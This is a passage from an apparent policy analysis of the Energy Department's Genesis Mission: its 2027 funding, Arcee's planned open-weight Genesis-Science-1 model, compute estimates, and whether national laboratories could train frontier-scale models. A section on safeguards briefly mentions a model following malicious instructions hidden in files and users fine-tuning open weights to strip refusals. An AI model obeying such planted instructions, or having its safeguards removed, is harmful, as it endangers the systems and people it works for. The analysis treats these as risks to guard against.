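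A pledge of this kind is worth less to DOE than the same amount in cash. Tokens and model access let scientists use existing models, but DOE cannot use them to pay salaries, buy chips or train a new model. Companies may also value them at the price they charge customers rather than at what they cost to supply. Only the share that consists of computing could go towards training, and FedScoop does not break down the total. The companies could benefit from the pledges, since scientists who learn to work with their models may keep using them after the free access ends.

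On the day the White House announced the agencies' $5 billion, its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House committee that total federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Some of the $5 billion may be money that agencies would have spent on research anyway.

### The 2027 budget

The White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion in 2027 for DOE's Office of AI and Quantum, created in late 2025. That is half the $2.4 billion a year that the first FASST bill proposed, and it would also have to cover quantum computing. FedScoop reported that both chambers rejected the request, but the Senate's rejection was only the position of its appropriations committee. The full Senate had not yet voted on any of its 2027 spending bills.

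The Senate Appropriations Committee's (2026) draft energy bill, released on 12 November, would allow DOE to spend up to about $467.8 million on Genesis work across three offices. The full amount is less than a fifth of FASST's proposed yearly budget and slightly less than Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of training Grok 4, one of the largest training runs of 2025.

The House Appropriations Committee supported the mission but asked DOE for more detail on costs and infrastructure, according to the earth-science society AGU (2026). The committee's *FY27 Energy Water Bill Summary* includes support for Genesis in the budget of the Office of Science, which would receive $8.525 billion, $125 million more than in 2026.

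Neither bill has become law. A continuing resolution, a stopgap law that mostly keeps spending at the previous year's level, funds the government until 11 December 2026. By late November the House had passed three of the 12 regular spending bills, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), a law firm's analysis. Democrats had just won control of both chambers starting in January, and some of their leaders preferred to wait until then.

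*Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (Akin, 2026) reports that by early December the White House budget office had sent Congress a list of exceptions it wanted in a new stopgap funding bill, which would run to 31 March 2027. Akin's examples include a Moon programme, missile defence and submarines, but not Genesis. If Congress agreed to this timetable, DOE would spend the first half of the 2027 budget year, which began in October, at roughly 2026 levels.

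Gil argues that the mission deserves more money because it has shown it can deliver and only its funding limits its effect. He told FedScoop that Genesis would take a decade and could not reach its intended scale unless Congress made it "their own". DOE could fund fewer than 6% of the 5,000 proposals, which gives his argument some support, though this shows demand for grants and not how good the rejected ideas were. Gil wants to double the productivity of the country's yearly research spending, which he puts at roughly $1 trillion, but he and the laboratory directors declined to tie success to any single result, according to MeriTalk. Without an agreed measure, Congress cannot easily judge what an extra $700 million would achieve.

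### Who pays for Genesis

When DOE reorganised its science offices in late 2025, scientists immediately began to worry that other research would suffer. The journalist Adrian Cho reported fears that DOE would form the new offices from parts of the Office of Science, the country's largest funder of the physical sciences. Observers told him that the Office of Science could be left with only the subjects that nobody else wanted.

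The 2027 request gave them reason for concern. According to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, the White House sought $8.38 billion for all the programmes under Gil, only $116 million more than in 2026. If this total includes the $1.2 billion for AI and quantum, as seems likely, about $1.1 billion less than in 2026 would remain for everything else. Some of that difference could be money for existing work that DOE planned to move into the new office. But the request also contained real cuts, and the American Institute of Physics reported that it would reduce spending on Earth-system modelling by 76% and direct the remaining money towards AI and Genesis.

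Critics made a similar point about the National Science Foundation. Ramzanali, an AI policy specialist now at Vanderbilt University, welcomed the $293 million for the national challenges but worried that the White House also wanted to cut the foundation's budget by 55%. Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* puts that budget at about $8.8 billion in 2026, against a request of $4.0 billion for 2027. The cut would be about 16 times the funding for the Genesis competition.

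A more serious accusation is that DOE diverted money Congress had already approved for 2026. In an April post on a company's blog, Almeida (2026) claimed that nuclear physics programmes at the laboratories had lost about a third of their budgets because DOE was moving the money to Genesis. Congress had just rejected a 7% cut to the Office of Science, so a transfer on this scale would have sidestepped its decision. A company blog is weak evidence for such a precise claim, but similar reports were common enough by November that the American Institute of Physics asked Gil about them. He disputed that his office was diverting research funds, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

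Part of the disagreement may be about definitions. If DOE cuts a physicist's grant and then pays the same physicist to build an AI model of a particle accelerator, Gil could fairly call this continued support for physics, while the physicist's former students, who no longer have an experiment to run, could fairly call it a diversion. Spending figures for each programme before and after the change would show how much money moved.

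Other research could still lose funding under Congress's plans. The House bill would raise the Office of Science's budget by about 1.5%, so any increase for Genesis beyond $125 million would have to come from the office's other research. The Senate's $467.8 million is a ceiling, which would at least limit how much DOE could shift into the mission.

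## Genesis-Science-1, the first open model of the Genesis Mission

On 22 July 2026, DOE and the San Francisco startup Arcee AI announced Genesis-Science-1 (GS1), an open model for scientific research. Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) describes a "trillion-parameter-class" language model with open weights, so anyone will be able to download and run it. The trillion-parameter models that Argonne and Oak Ridge worked on never got past short tests, so GS1 would be the first of that size from a DOE programme. Arcee is training it on computing that the company arranged itself.

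Arcee promised to release the weights, a technical report and public demonstrations "later this year". By early December 2026 it does not appear to have released any of these, or any test results, so the public knows GS1 only from its developers' plans. After mid-September the company's home page, *Building Open Intelligence*, still listed GS1 only as an announcement. Neither Arcee nor DOE has named a licence for the weights. Arcee released an earlier model, Trinity-Large-Thinking, under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*. Arcee may well choose the same licence for GS1, which would let anyone use, change and sell the model.

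### Training on unfinished research

Arcee wants GS1 to carry out long scientific computing tasks. Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* gives the example of a researcher who inherits an old Fortran program, a half-finished set of simulations and contradictory logs, and has to decide what to trust and what to run next.

The model will practise in "workbenches" that recreate such situations. Each will contain a real project's code, data, tools, documentation, partial results and failures. The first subjects are modernising code for supercomputers, analysing experiments, running simulation campaigns, materials science and energy systems. Contributors can also supply tests and verifiers, programs that check the model's work automatically. For example, if the model rewrites a Fortran program for GPUs, a verifier could check that the new version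 gives the same numbers as the old one, and reinforcement learning could reward the model for passing. Many scientific judgements have no such test, so the programme is also seeking scoring rubrics and expert reviewers.

GS1 will work through what Arcee calls a governed execution system. This software runs the model's tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can access. It saves progress, restarts failed steps and records every prompt, tool call, code change and dataset, so other scientists can inspect how the model reached its conclusion. Arcee counts a run as successful only if the model carries the work from a plan to a report, changes its approach when the evidence changes, and leaves a usable record.

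Because GS1's weights will be open, a laboratory could tune the model in-house on sensitive data. The laboratory could also run it on modest hardware. At 16 bits each, a trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes, which would fit in the GPU memory of three Aurora nodes, with little room left for the text the model is processing.

### Arcee and the Trinity models

Mark McQuade, who had worked at the model-hosting company Hugging Face, founded Arcee in 2023 to adapt other developers' models. In 2025 he decided to train new ones. *Arcee AI trained four models for $20 million* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that Arcee then had $30 million in the bank and spent 65% to 70% of it. *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (Dina, 2026) says the $20 million covered all of Arcee's 2025 models, including salaries and data. FASST's proposed annual budget for models was 25 times that amount.

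Trinity Large, the biggest of these models, is a mixture of experts with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active for each token. Arcee built it with two other companies. According to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar et al., 2026), Prime Intellect managed the GPU clusters and DatologyAI curated all the pretraining data. DatologyAI used language models to generate more than 8 trillion tokens of this data, mostly by rephrasing existing web pages.

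The first attempts to train Trinity Large failed. In a mixture of experts, a router decides which experts process each token, and the training software adjusts the router's scores to keep the experts about equally busy. The usual method changes the scores by a fixed amount regardless of the size of the imbalance, so they keep overshooting. In Trinity Large, the work became increasingly uneven until some experts collapsed and the model stopped improving. The team designed a method that makes small corrections for small imbalances and, being short of time, introduced it together with five other changes. Training then ran smoothly, but the team could not tell which change had solved the problem. GS1 may have two and a half times as many parameters as Trinity Large, and Argonne's failed 80-billion-parameter run shows that a method can work at one size and fail at a larger one.

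Before post-training, Trinity Large scored 44% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. An early post-trained version reached 63%, and Trinity-Large-Thinking, which reasons at length before answering, reached 76%. The Decoder reports 89% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Trinity came much closer to Opus on PinchBench, a test of agents, scoring 91.9 to Opus's 93.3. Arcee's models therefore seem better at carrying out tasks than at answering hard scientific questions. The large gains from post-training are encouraging for GS1, since the laboratories' tasks would be most useful at that stage.

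### How much compute a trillion parameters implies

For a mixture of experts, the formula for training compute counts only the active parameters:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Arcee trained Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens, which gives a training compute of 6 × 13 billion × 17 trillion, or about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give 4.1 × 10^25, which is 31 times too high and would wrongly put the model above the 10^25 threshold.

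| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity Nano | 6 billion | 1 billion | 10 trillion | 6.0 × 10^22 |
| Trinity Mini | 26 billion | 3 billion | 10 trillion | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 |

To reach the estimated total, each of Arcee's 2,048 NVIDIA B300 GPUs must have sustained about 230 teraflops for 33 days. Dash and colleagues got roughly 120 teraflops from each whole chip in their trillion-parameter test on Frontier. The B300 is several years newer and has a much higher peak speed, so by this rough comparison Arcee's cluster could easily have done this much work.

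The estimate leaves out post-training and the generation of synthetic data. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so generating 8 trillion tokens with a model that has 30 billion active parameters would have taken about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, more than a third of the compute used to train Trinity Large. The actual share depends on which models DatologyAI used.

Even without these extras, Trinity Large took about 14 times as much compute as Argonne's largest finished run. That is less than a seventh of 10^25 FLOP and about 1/75 of 10^26. At the speed Dash and colleagues measured, Frontier would need about 760,000 node-hours to train Trinity Large, slightly more than a median INCITE award, though a mixture of experts might run more slowly.

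Neither Arcee nor DOE has published the number of active parameters or training tokens for GS1. If the model has a trillion parameters and the same proportion of them are active as in Trinity Large, about 33 billion would be active. Training it on 25 trillion tokens would then take 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, about half of the lower threshold. To reach frontier scale on the same number of tokens, it would need

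active parameters = 10^26 ÷ (6 × 25 trillion) ≈ 670 billion

GS1 is very unlikely to reach 10^26 FLOP. Two-thirds of the model would have to be active for every token, which would defeat the purpose of a mixture of experts. With 33 billion active parameters, Arcee would instead need about 510 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as it used for Trinity Large. GS1 could pass 10^25 FLOP more easily, since 67 billion active parameters and 25 trillion tokens would be enough.

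It is also unclear what to count, because Arcee plans to build GS1 on its next generation of Trinity models. If that means continuing to train a general Trinity model on scientific material, most of the compute will have gone into the general model, and DOE's data may make up only a small part of GS1's training data. Mathematics, code and science made up a larger share of Trinity Large's training data in its last phases, and the final phase contained about 2.5 trillion tokens. Arcee could add the laboratories' material at a similar point in GS1's training.

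### The Genesis Open Models Initiative

GS1 is part of the Genesis Open Models Initiative, which the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) launched on 7 August 2026. The department invited companies, universities and laboratories to contribute open-weight models, scientific data or help with fine-tuning. It wants contributed models to have transparent provenance, so that users can find out how developers trained them. In its announcement, Arcee similarly argues for American models on the grounds that institutions with sensitive work care who trained a model and under which country's laws. On the initiative's website, which Argonne hosts, the department names Arcee as the only industry partner so far.

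Arcee originally gave outside organisations until 6 August, two weeks after the announcement, to offer data for pretraining GS1. DOE extended the deadline to 14 August and asked for the data itself by 28 August. Contributors of post-training tasks had to deliver them by 14 September, leaving only 15 weeks to release the model by the end of 2026. DOE expects to open new rounds every three months, but those contributions will probably arrive too late for GS1 and go into later models.

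### Who the developer is

Arcee and DOE have divided the work as follows:

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Securing the computing | Arcee |
| Curating the training data | Arcee, partly from material that laboratories and outside contributors supply |
| Pretraining and post-training | Arcee |
| Building the workbenches and the execution system | Arcee, from materials that DOE has approved |
| Choosing research problems and designing evaluations | DOE scientists and engineers |
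| Judging whether the model's scientific work is sound | DOE scientists and engineers |
| Conducting the evaluation and releasing the weights | Arcee |

On these facts, Arcee is best described as the developer. It chooses the architecture, runs the training and holds the weights until it publishes them. DOE supplies data and checks the results, which makes it closer to a sponsor or a demanding customer. In this sense GS1 is not a federal model, and DOE will not have shown that a laboratory can train a large model.

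DOE, however, calls GS1 its "First Open-Weight Model" on the initiative's website. The department started the programme, chooses the research problems and controls which of its data Arcee can use. Gil describes the model as "answerable to the scientists who do" the laboratories' work, but neither DOE nor Arcee has announced that those scientists could delay or stop a release. Arcee calls GS1 a joint effort in its announcement.

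The agreement between DOE and Arcee is not public, but it presumably covers who pays, who owns the weights and who decides when to publish, so it might settle which of them is the developer. Garfinkle reports that Arcee will spend part of its latest funding round, at least $150 million according to an unnamed source, on growing its partnership with DOE. This suggests that Arcee is paying for at least some of the work, though the money could also go towards staff for contracts that DOE pays for. If DOE owned the weights or had the final decision on release, it would have a much stronger claim to be the developer, even though Arcee ran the GPUs. Legal responsibility for the release is a separate question because each law defines "developer" differently.

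### What the gates and the sandbox protect

DOE reviews applications from outside contributors in five stages, which it calls gates:

1. Scientific fit: whether the material suits the programme's subjects.
2. Rights and handling: who owns the material and how the programme may use it.
3. Expert and evaluation readiness: whether people and tests are available to support it.
4. Technical integration: whether Arcee can use it in training.
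5. Final selection by the programme.

DOE and Arcee list the gates without defining them, so these descriptions are partly inferred from the application form. The gates apply to contributions, not to the finished model. The form asks only for a description of the material, so applicants do not hand over sensitive files before DOE selects them. Contributors keep ownership and set their own terms of use. Those terms may be hard to enforce, because anyone who downloads the weights also gets whatever the model has learned from the material.

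Material from the laboratories must also pass DOE's existing release review before Arcee can train on it. This is probably the most important protection for the public, because nobody can extract a secret from a model that was not trained on it. DOE and Arcee do not explain what the review of GS1 training material will check. A review that examines one document at a time could miss risks that arise only when a model combines many harmless documents.

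The other controls apply while GS1 is working. People must approve decisions about safety, security, publication or the use of computing resources, and GS1 will not get "blanket access to DOE systems". The sandbox limits the damage if the model makes a mistake or follows a malicious instruction hidden in a file. These controls are sensible for a model that will run code on government computers, but they are part of the execution system, not the weights.

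| Control | What it protects | Effect once anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| DOE's release review | Sensitive laboratory material | Lasts, for anything kept out of training |
| The five gates | Contributors' rights and the quality of the training data | Lasts, for anything kept out of training |
| Sandboxed tools and limited access | DOE's computers and data | None on other people's machines |
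| Human approvals | DOE's computing time, publications and security | None unless the new user sets them up |
| Records of each run | The ability to check results | None unless the new user keeps them |

The U.S. Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* page acknowledges this limit. It says that open weights do not remove the need for sandboxes and audit logs, and that the institution using the model must design and enforce its own controls. That is reasonable advice for a university or a hospital, but it offers no protection against someone who downloads the model to cause harm.

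### No announced hazard test

Neither DOE nor Arcee has announced a test of whether GS1 could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon. The evaluations they describe measure scientific work, such as whether a result is sound and whether another researcher could reproduce it. Outside contributors will get early access to evaluate the model, and some may notice dangerous abilities, but the programme has not asked them to look for any. The evaluation section of Trinity Large's technical report covers only ability and speed, which gives little reason to expect Arcee to publish hazard tests for GS1. DOE and Arcee could be planning tests in private, and DOE staff already test other developers' models for nuclear risks.

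Such a test matters more for open weights than for a model that stays on its developer's servers. A company can withdraw a hosted model or block a user, but Arcee could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. Users can also fine-tune an open model to remove its refusals, so a useful test would have to measure what GS1 can do after such fine-tuning. Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that open models could be misused for cyber or biological attacks. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but that does not make the risk less real.

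GS1 may add little to the existing danger. According to Mint, Chinese open models still outperform American ones, so an attacker could use one of those instead. McQuade told Garfinkle that Arcee's goal is to catch up with China, and a model that only matched China's would give attackers few new abilities.

The planned training is a reason for more caution because Arcee wants GS1 to repair unfamiliar code, work for long periods and recover when a tool fails, skills that would also help an attacker break into a computer system. DOE is particularly looking for research tasks that standard AI evaluations cover poorly. If GS1 learns skills that ordinary tests do not measure, ordinary hazard tests may also miss some of its dangerous abilities. The laboratories that supplied the tasks would be in the best position to design better hazard tests.

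Arcee may also be pressed for time when it decides how long to test GS1 before publishing the weights, because the model has an accelerated schedule and a public promise of release by the end of the year. Time was also short for Trinity Large. Sirovatka and colleagues describe its first post-trained version as a preliminary release, because they had spent most of their time on the cluster on pretraining.

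## Whether a laboratory could train at frontier scale

A laboratory that wanted to train a large model itself, as Arcee is doing with Genesis-Science-1, would probably use DOE's machines. The largest published language-model run on those machines reached at most 1/600 of frontier scale. DOE is now adding machines built mainly for AI, and one of them could in theory pass 10^26 FLOP in two weeks. But that machine does not exist yet, and private companies will pay for much of the new capacity and control some of its computing time.

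### Lux and the machines still to come

| Machine | Laboratory | Chips | Who pays | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | about 4,030 AMD MI355X | DOE and AMD | Open to users since 16 November |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 NVIDIA Blackwell | Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle, terms unpublished | Due in 2026, no sign that it has opened |
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 NVIDIA Blackwell | Same partnership, terms unpublished | In planning, no opening date |
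| Doudna | Lawrence Berkeley | NVIDIA Vera Rubin, number unclear | DOE | Due in 2026, no sign that it has opened |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD MI430X, number unclear | DOE, under a deal with AMD | Delivery in 2028 |

Scientists can use only Lux so far. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* announced it for early 2026, so it opened most of a year late. AMD is sharing the cost under a $1 billion deal that also covers Discovery, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which runs Lux for DOE, says it has more than 4,000 chips in more than 500 nodes. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026) calculates 4,030 chips by dividing the machine's peak speed by AMD's rating for one chip.

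Lux ranked 14th on the November Top500 list, with about a sixth of Frontier's score. But its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is about two-thirds of Frontier's, and it has a tenth as many chips.

The two Argonne machines have made less visible progress. In October 2025 the Department of Energy said in *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* that construction of Equinox would begin immediately and that the machine would arrive in 2026. Reports from 2026 conflict. In its account of a public talk that May by Energy Secretary Chris Wright and an NVIDIA executive, gentic.news reported that installation of Equinox was under way. But a month later Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still described both machines as "in the planning stages", and in July ALCF described them as in early development. Argonne is the better source on installation because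 it plans to put Equinox in its own building.

In November 2026, Argonne switched on two smaller systems. TARA has 2,688 NVIDIA GH200 chips and Minerva has 64 newer ones, according to DonanımHaber's Turkish news report *2.688 NVIDIA çipiyle güçlendirilen süper bilgisayar, bilimsel keşifleri hızlandıracak*. Argonne uses them with two older systems to run more than 50 existing models and to let AI agents plan experiments and operate laboratory equipment. If Argonne used TARA for training instead, it could perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days at 35% of peak.

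Solstice would be the second phase of the Argonne project and would draw 200 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't*. Neither DOE nor Argonne seems to have published who will own it. Lux's ownership is not much clearer, since DOE and AMD describe a co-investment without explaining who owns what.

Doudna will succeed Perlmutter at Lawrence Berkeley. DOE chose Dell to build it with NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell. Doudna was not among the ten fastest machines on the November list, which is weak evidence that it was not yet running at full size. Discovery, the successor to Frontier, will not open to users until 2029, according to Converge Digest's *HPE to Build Discovery Supercomputer and Lux AI Cluster for ORNL*. Its builder, HPE, promises up to ten times Frontier's "application productivity",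 but that claim is about scientific programs in general and is not a measure of how fast Discovery would train a language model.

### Argonne's search for $6 billion

On 21 July 2026 Argonne published a request for information, which seeks ideas from companies and others before any contract exists, for a National Genesis Mission Supercomputing Center of Innovation. The centre would be on the laboratory's campus and have the computing power of 100,000 GPUs. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that NVIDIA had signed up as an "anchor partner" to supply the chips. Argonne wanted private investors to pay for most of the centre and estimated that the initial phase would need at least $6 billion of private investment in its first 18 months. If that phase includes all 100,000 chips, this is at least $60,000 per chip, including servers, networking,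 cooling and buildings.

The centre closely resembles Solstice, with the same laboratory, supplier and number of chips, but neither Smith nor Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (2026) mentions Solstice, so the connection is an inference. Argonne was also looking for one or more partners to integrate the system or provide its infrastructure, which would presumably have been Oracle's role in Solstice. Most likely, the 2025 partnership did not come with enough money to build Solstice, and Argonne was looking for new investors for it under a new name. The two may also be separate projects, in which case Argonne was planning 200,000 GPUs on one campus before it had opened the first 10,000.

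Responses were due on 21 August. Argonne does not appear to have announced an investor, a contract or a start date by early December. A request for information is not binding, so negotiations could be continuing, or it could be that no one offered the money.

### Ninety days on each machine

The formula for training compute can be applied to each machine. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, and 35% of peak speed is within the range that Epoch AI considers typical of large runs. For Solstice:

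100,000 chips × 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.35 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 6.8 × 10^26 FLOP

The 2.5 × 10^15 figure is the approximate 16-bit peak of one Blackwell chip. NVIDIA sells several versions, some about 10% slower, and DOE has not specified which one Argonne will get. The companies' own figure for Solstice and Equinox together is 2,200 exaflops, which HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* warned readers not to compare directly with Top500 scores. That is 2 × 10^16 FLOP per second for each chip, eight times the 16-bit peak. Such a high speed is plausible only with very coarse 4-bit arithmetic, which is useful for running finished models but rarely for training them.

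Lux's published training speed of 20 exaflops also assumes 8-bit numbers, and its 16-bit speed is about half that. The figures for Frontier and Aurora come from the node counts and 16-bit chip speeds that their users have published. El Capitan has about 44,500 MI300A chips, which AMD rates at roughly 980 teraflops each in 16-bit arithmetic. That count roughly agrees with TechRadar's calculation that El Capitan's Top500 score is 64% of its 64-bit peak, which implies a peak of about 2.8 exaflops, or about 46,000 chips at 61 teraflops each.

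| Machine | Chips | 16-bit peak per chip (teraflops) | Whole machine at 35% of peak (FLOP) | A fifth of the machine at 20% of peak (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 39,424 | 383 | 4.1 × 10^25 | 4.7 × 10^24 |
| Aurora | 63,744 | 458 | 7.9 × 10^25 | 9.1 × 10^24 |
| El Capitan | about 44,500 | about 980 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
| Lux | about 4,030 | about 2,500 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^24 |
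| Equinox | 10,000 | about 2,500 | 6.8 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| Solstice | 100,000 | about 2,500 | 6.8 × 10^26 | 7.8 × 10^25 |

A training run using all of El Capitan would reach frontier scale in about 76 days. No other machine now running would do so within 90 days. Aurora would need 113 days, Frontier 219 and Lux 328. Lux would have trouble reaching 10^26 FLOP at all, because its 3.5 million node-hours a year would yield only 8.8 × 10^25. Solstice, which is not yet running, would need 13 days.

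The last column is closer to what a laboratory team could expect. INCITE generally expects a job to fill a fifth of the machine, but the language-model teams on Frontier and Aurora used about 5% or less. Their longer runs achieved roughly 10% to 30% of peak performance.

Newer chips would not necessarily reach a higher share of their peak speed. Training Arcee's Trinity Large, a mixture-of-experts model, averaged only about a tenth of the peak speed of its Blackwell chips. Such models often fall further below peak than conventional models because they do less arithmetic for every byte moved between chips.

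On these assumptions, no DOE machine, built or planned, reaches 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Solstice comes close, and would pass 10^26 if the run used a little over a quarter of its chips. El Capitan barely exceeds 10^25. Even a fifth of Frontier for 90 days would take 4.3 million node-hours, more than twice the largest award INCITE expects to make.

A training run on Solstice would also have to continue through frequent node failures. If Solstice has eight chips per node, as Lux does, it will have 12,500 nodes. At Foreman's estimate of one failure per node per year, about 34 nodes would fail every day. Companies train through failures at this rate, but Argonne's tools for replacing bad nodes have been proven only on runs of a few hundred nodes.

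### Who decides what runs

A 90-day run on all of Frontier would use 21 million node-hours, 58% of what INCITE awarded there for 2026, and displace about 29 average projects. DOE could legally make room for the run because it approves INCITE's awards. But the run would take computing time from fusion, climate and materials research, the fields DOE says the model would help.

El Capitan, the only existing machine that could reach frontier scale in 90 days, has no such queue of outside users, and the NNSA decides what runs there. The agency could in principle use the whole computer to train a language model for three months. That would displace three months of nuclear weapons simulations, which the NNSA bought the machine to run. No public evidence suggests that the agency has considered this.

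Half of the time on Lux goes to the Genesis Mission, and the other half is for paying partners. One of them, AMD, will use some of that half for development and testing and bring in other customers. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility requires a partner to buy at least 175,000 node-hours over six months, enough to run 400 nodes for 18 days or about 40 nodes continuously. The facility also allows jobs on nearly the full machine and lets partners keep their results private.

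The smallest package would supply about 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP at 35% of peak. This is somewhat more than a project at the top of INCITE's usual range could get from Frontier at the speed Dash and colleagues measured. A company with enough money could therefore train a larger private model at Oak Ridge than most government scientists could train there for the public, and it would face less competition for access.

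The Genesis half of Lux could supply about 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP a year if every node-hour went to training at 35% of peak. AMD lists three kinds of Genesis projects with time on it: the design of fusion power plants, forecasts of river flow and temperature in the Tennessee Valley, and a "foundation model factory" for materials and manufacturing. The factory will make a series of custom models for problems such as the internal structure of 3D-printed alloys. None of these projects needs a single very large training run, and teams on the mission's almost 300 other projects might also want time.

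Private money would complicate this further on Solstice. In its request, Argonne asks who might use, sponsor or reserve capacity at the new centre, and how to govern it and divide its time. Washington Technology reports that Argonne also asks about co-funding and consortium structures, and Smith mentions a consortium of universities and medical centres. All of these groups would have a claim on the machine before a laboratory team started a training run. Investors who put up $6 billion would also expect a return, and a laboratory that used the whole machine for a month would keep paying customers off it. Unless DOE negotiates a guaranteed share before construction, Argonne could host a frontier-scale computer but be unable to train a frontier-scale model on it.

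### Money, people and text

Money is less of an obstacle to a 10^26 FLOP training run than the price of Solstice suggests. If Solstice costs $6 billion and lasts five years, its hardware costs about $3.3 million a day. The 13 days needed for 10^26 FLOP would cost about $43 million, before electricity, staff and profit. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 gives a similar order of magnitude, about $100 million for 10^26 FLOP, which is about a fifth of the ceiling for Genesis work in the Senate's 2027 draft. DOE could also rent a commercial cluster for a few weeks instead of buying a machine.

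The Vanguard USA reports that DOE awarded $159 million to 12 second-phase Genesis projects, an average of about $13 million. If one project spent its whole award on computing at Grok 4's price, it could buy about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the low end of the estimated range for GPT-4. Industry contributions could also help, but they come in small amounts. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) describes a $60 million commitment from Microsoft, including $40 million in cloud and AI credits for researchers over three years, and calls it "a mere drop in the bucket". If one team received all the credits, they might pay for a run a little under half of frontier scale, but Microsoft is offering them to many teams.

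The final training run is only part of the cost. Developers usually run many smaller experiments first, and some full attempts fail, as happened during the development of Huginn and Trinity Large. A laboratory that had budgeted for only one run would lack the money to start over if the model diverged halfway through. A realistic budget for a first attempt at 10^26 FLOP would probably be several hundred million dollars, most or all of what the Senate draft allows for everything in Genesis.

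Staff would be harder to find than money. At an assumed $350,000 a year per person for salary, benefits and overhead, the 100 people that Stevens wanted for each FASST model would cost $35 million a year, and a team the size of Llama 3's would cost $114 million. Laboratories could pay for that, but few people have run training at this scale, and nearly all of them work for companies. Laboratory employees work for a contractor, so they are not on the civil service pay scale. But DOE reimburses their salaries and oversees the contractor's pay plans, and no laboratory can offer company shares that might multiply in value.

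Argonne's and Oak Ridge's engineers know a great deal about supercomputers, and Argonne has been training people since AuroraGPT began. Still, a run of 10^26 FLOP would be about 600 times larger than any run publicly known to have finished on a DOE machine. Problems appeared at much smaller increases in scale, as with Argonne's failed 80-billion-parameter run.

Arcee's history is evidence that a newcomer can move quickly, and a laboratory could hire the same kind of outside help with its cluster and data. The laboratory's chip suppliers would also have reason to help, since AMD already works with partners on Lux to improve their software's performance. But Trinity Large's training run was about 75 times smaller than a frontier-scale run, so Arcee's example is better evidence that a laboratory could make early progress than that it could reach frontier scale.

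A laboratory could also run short of text. To use 10^26 FLOP on FORGE's 257 billion tokens of scientific articles alone, it would need a conventional model with 65 trillion parameters, which would memorise the articles. With 20 trillion tokens, the model would need a more reasonable 830 billion parameters, but the articles would make up about 1% of the training text. The rest would be web pages, code and synthetic text, much the same material that companies use.

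A laboratory could also turn the images, sensor readings and simulation output from DOE's facilities into tokens. But nobody knows how much of this data would improve a general model, and most of it is not ready for training. Gil told FedScoop that making data ready for AI is not the same as making it available to download, and that DOE's scientific instruments need upgrades. The datasets prepared so far are useful for domain models but are only a small start toward a general one.

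### How far the frontier will have moved

If the growth that Epoch AI measured has continued, the largest training runs of mid-2026 used nearly four times as much compute as all of Solstice could supply in 90 days. A company would need about 370,000 Blackwell chips to complete a run of that size in 90 days.

Solstice has no opening date, so any figure for the gap at its launch is a guess. Suppose Argonne finds investors in early 2027 and finishes the first phase 18 months later, in mid-2028. At fivefold growth a year, the largest runs would by then use about 6 × 10^28 FLOP, about 90 times what all of Solstice could supply in 90 days. Growth may slow, because chips, power stations and money are limited. If training compute only doubled each year from mid-2026, the largest runs would still use about 15 times what Solstice could supply in 90 days.

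Commercial capacity was already ahead in 2025. At 35% of peak, Solstice could complete about 11 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month, while Lee estimated in 2025 that the largest commercial data centre could complete more than 20. Argonne describes its planned centre as the world's largest AI computing resource dedicated to science, engineering and medicine. That may well be true, but the centre would still be smaller than a single company's computing resources.

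Developers keep finding ways to get better results from the same compute, and a laboratory could copy the published ones. A later laboratory run of 10^26 FLOP could therefore produce a better model than Grok 3 was in 2025. The laboratory's model would probably still trail the best commercial models of its own year, because their developers would also have unpublished methods and far more compute.

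### Could, could not and need not

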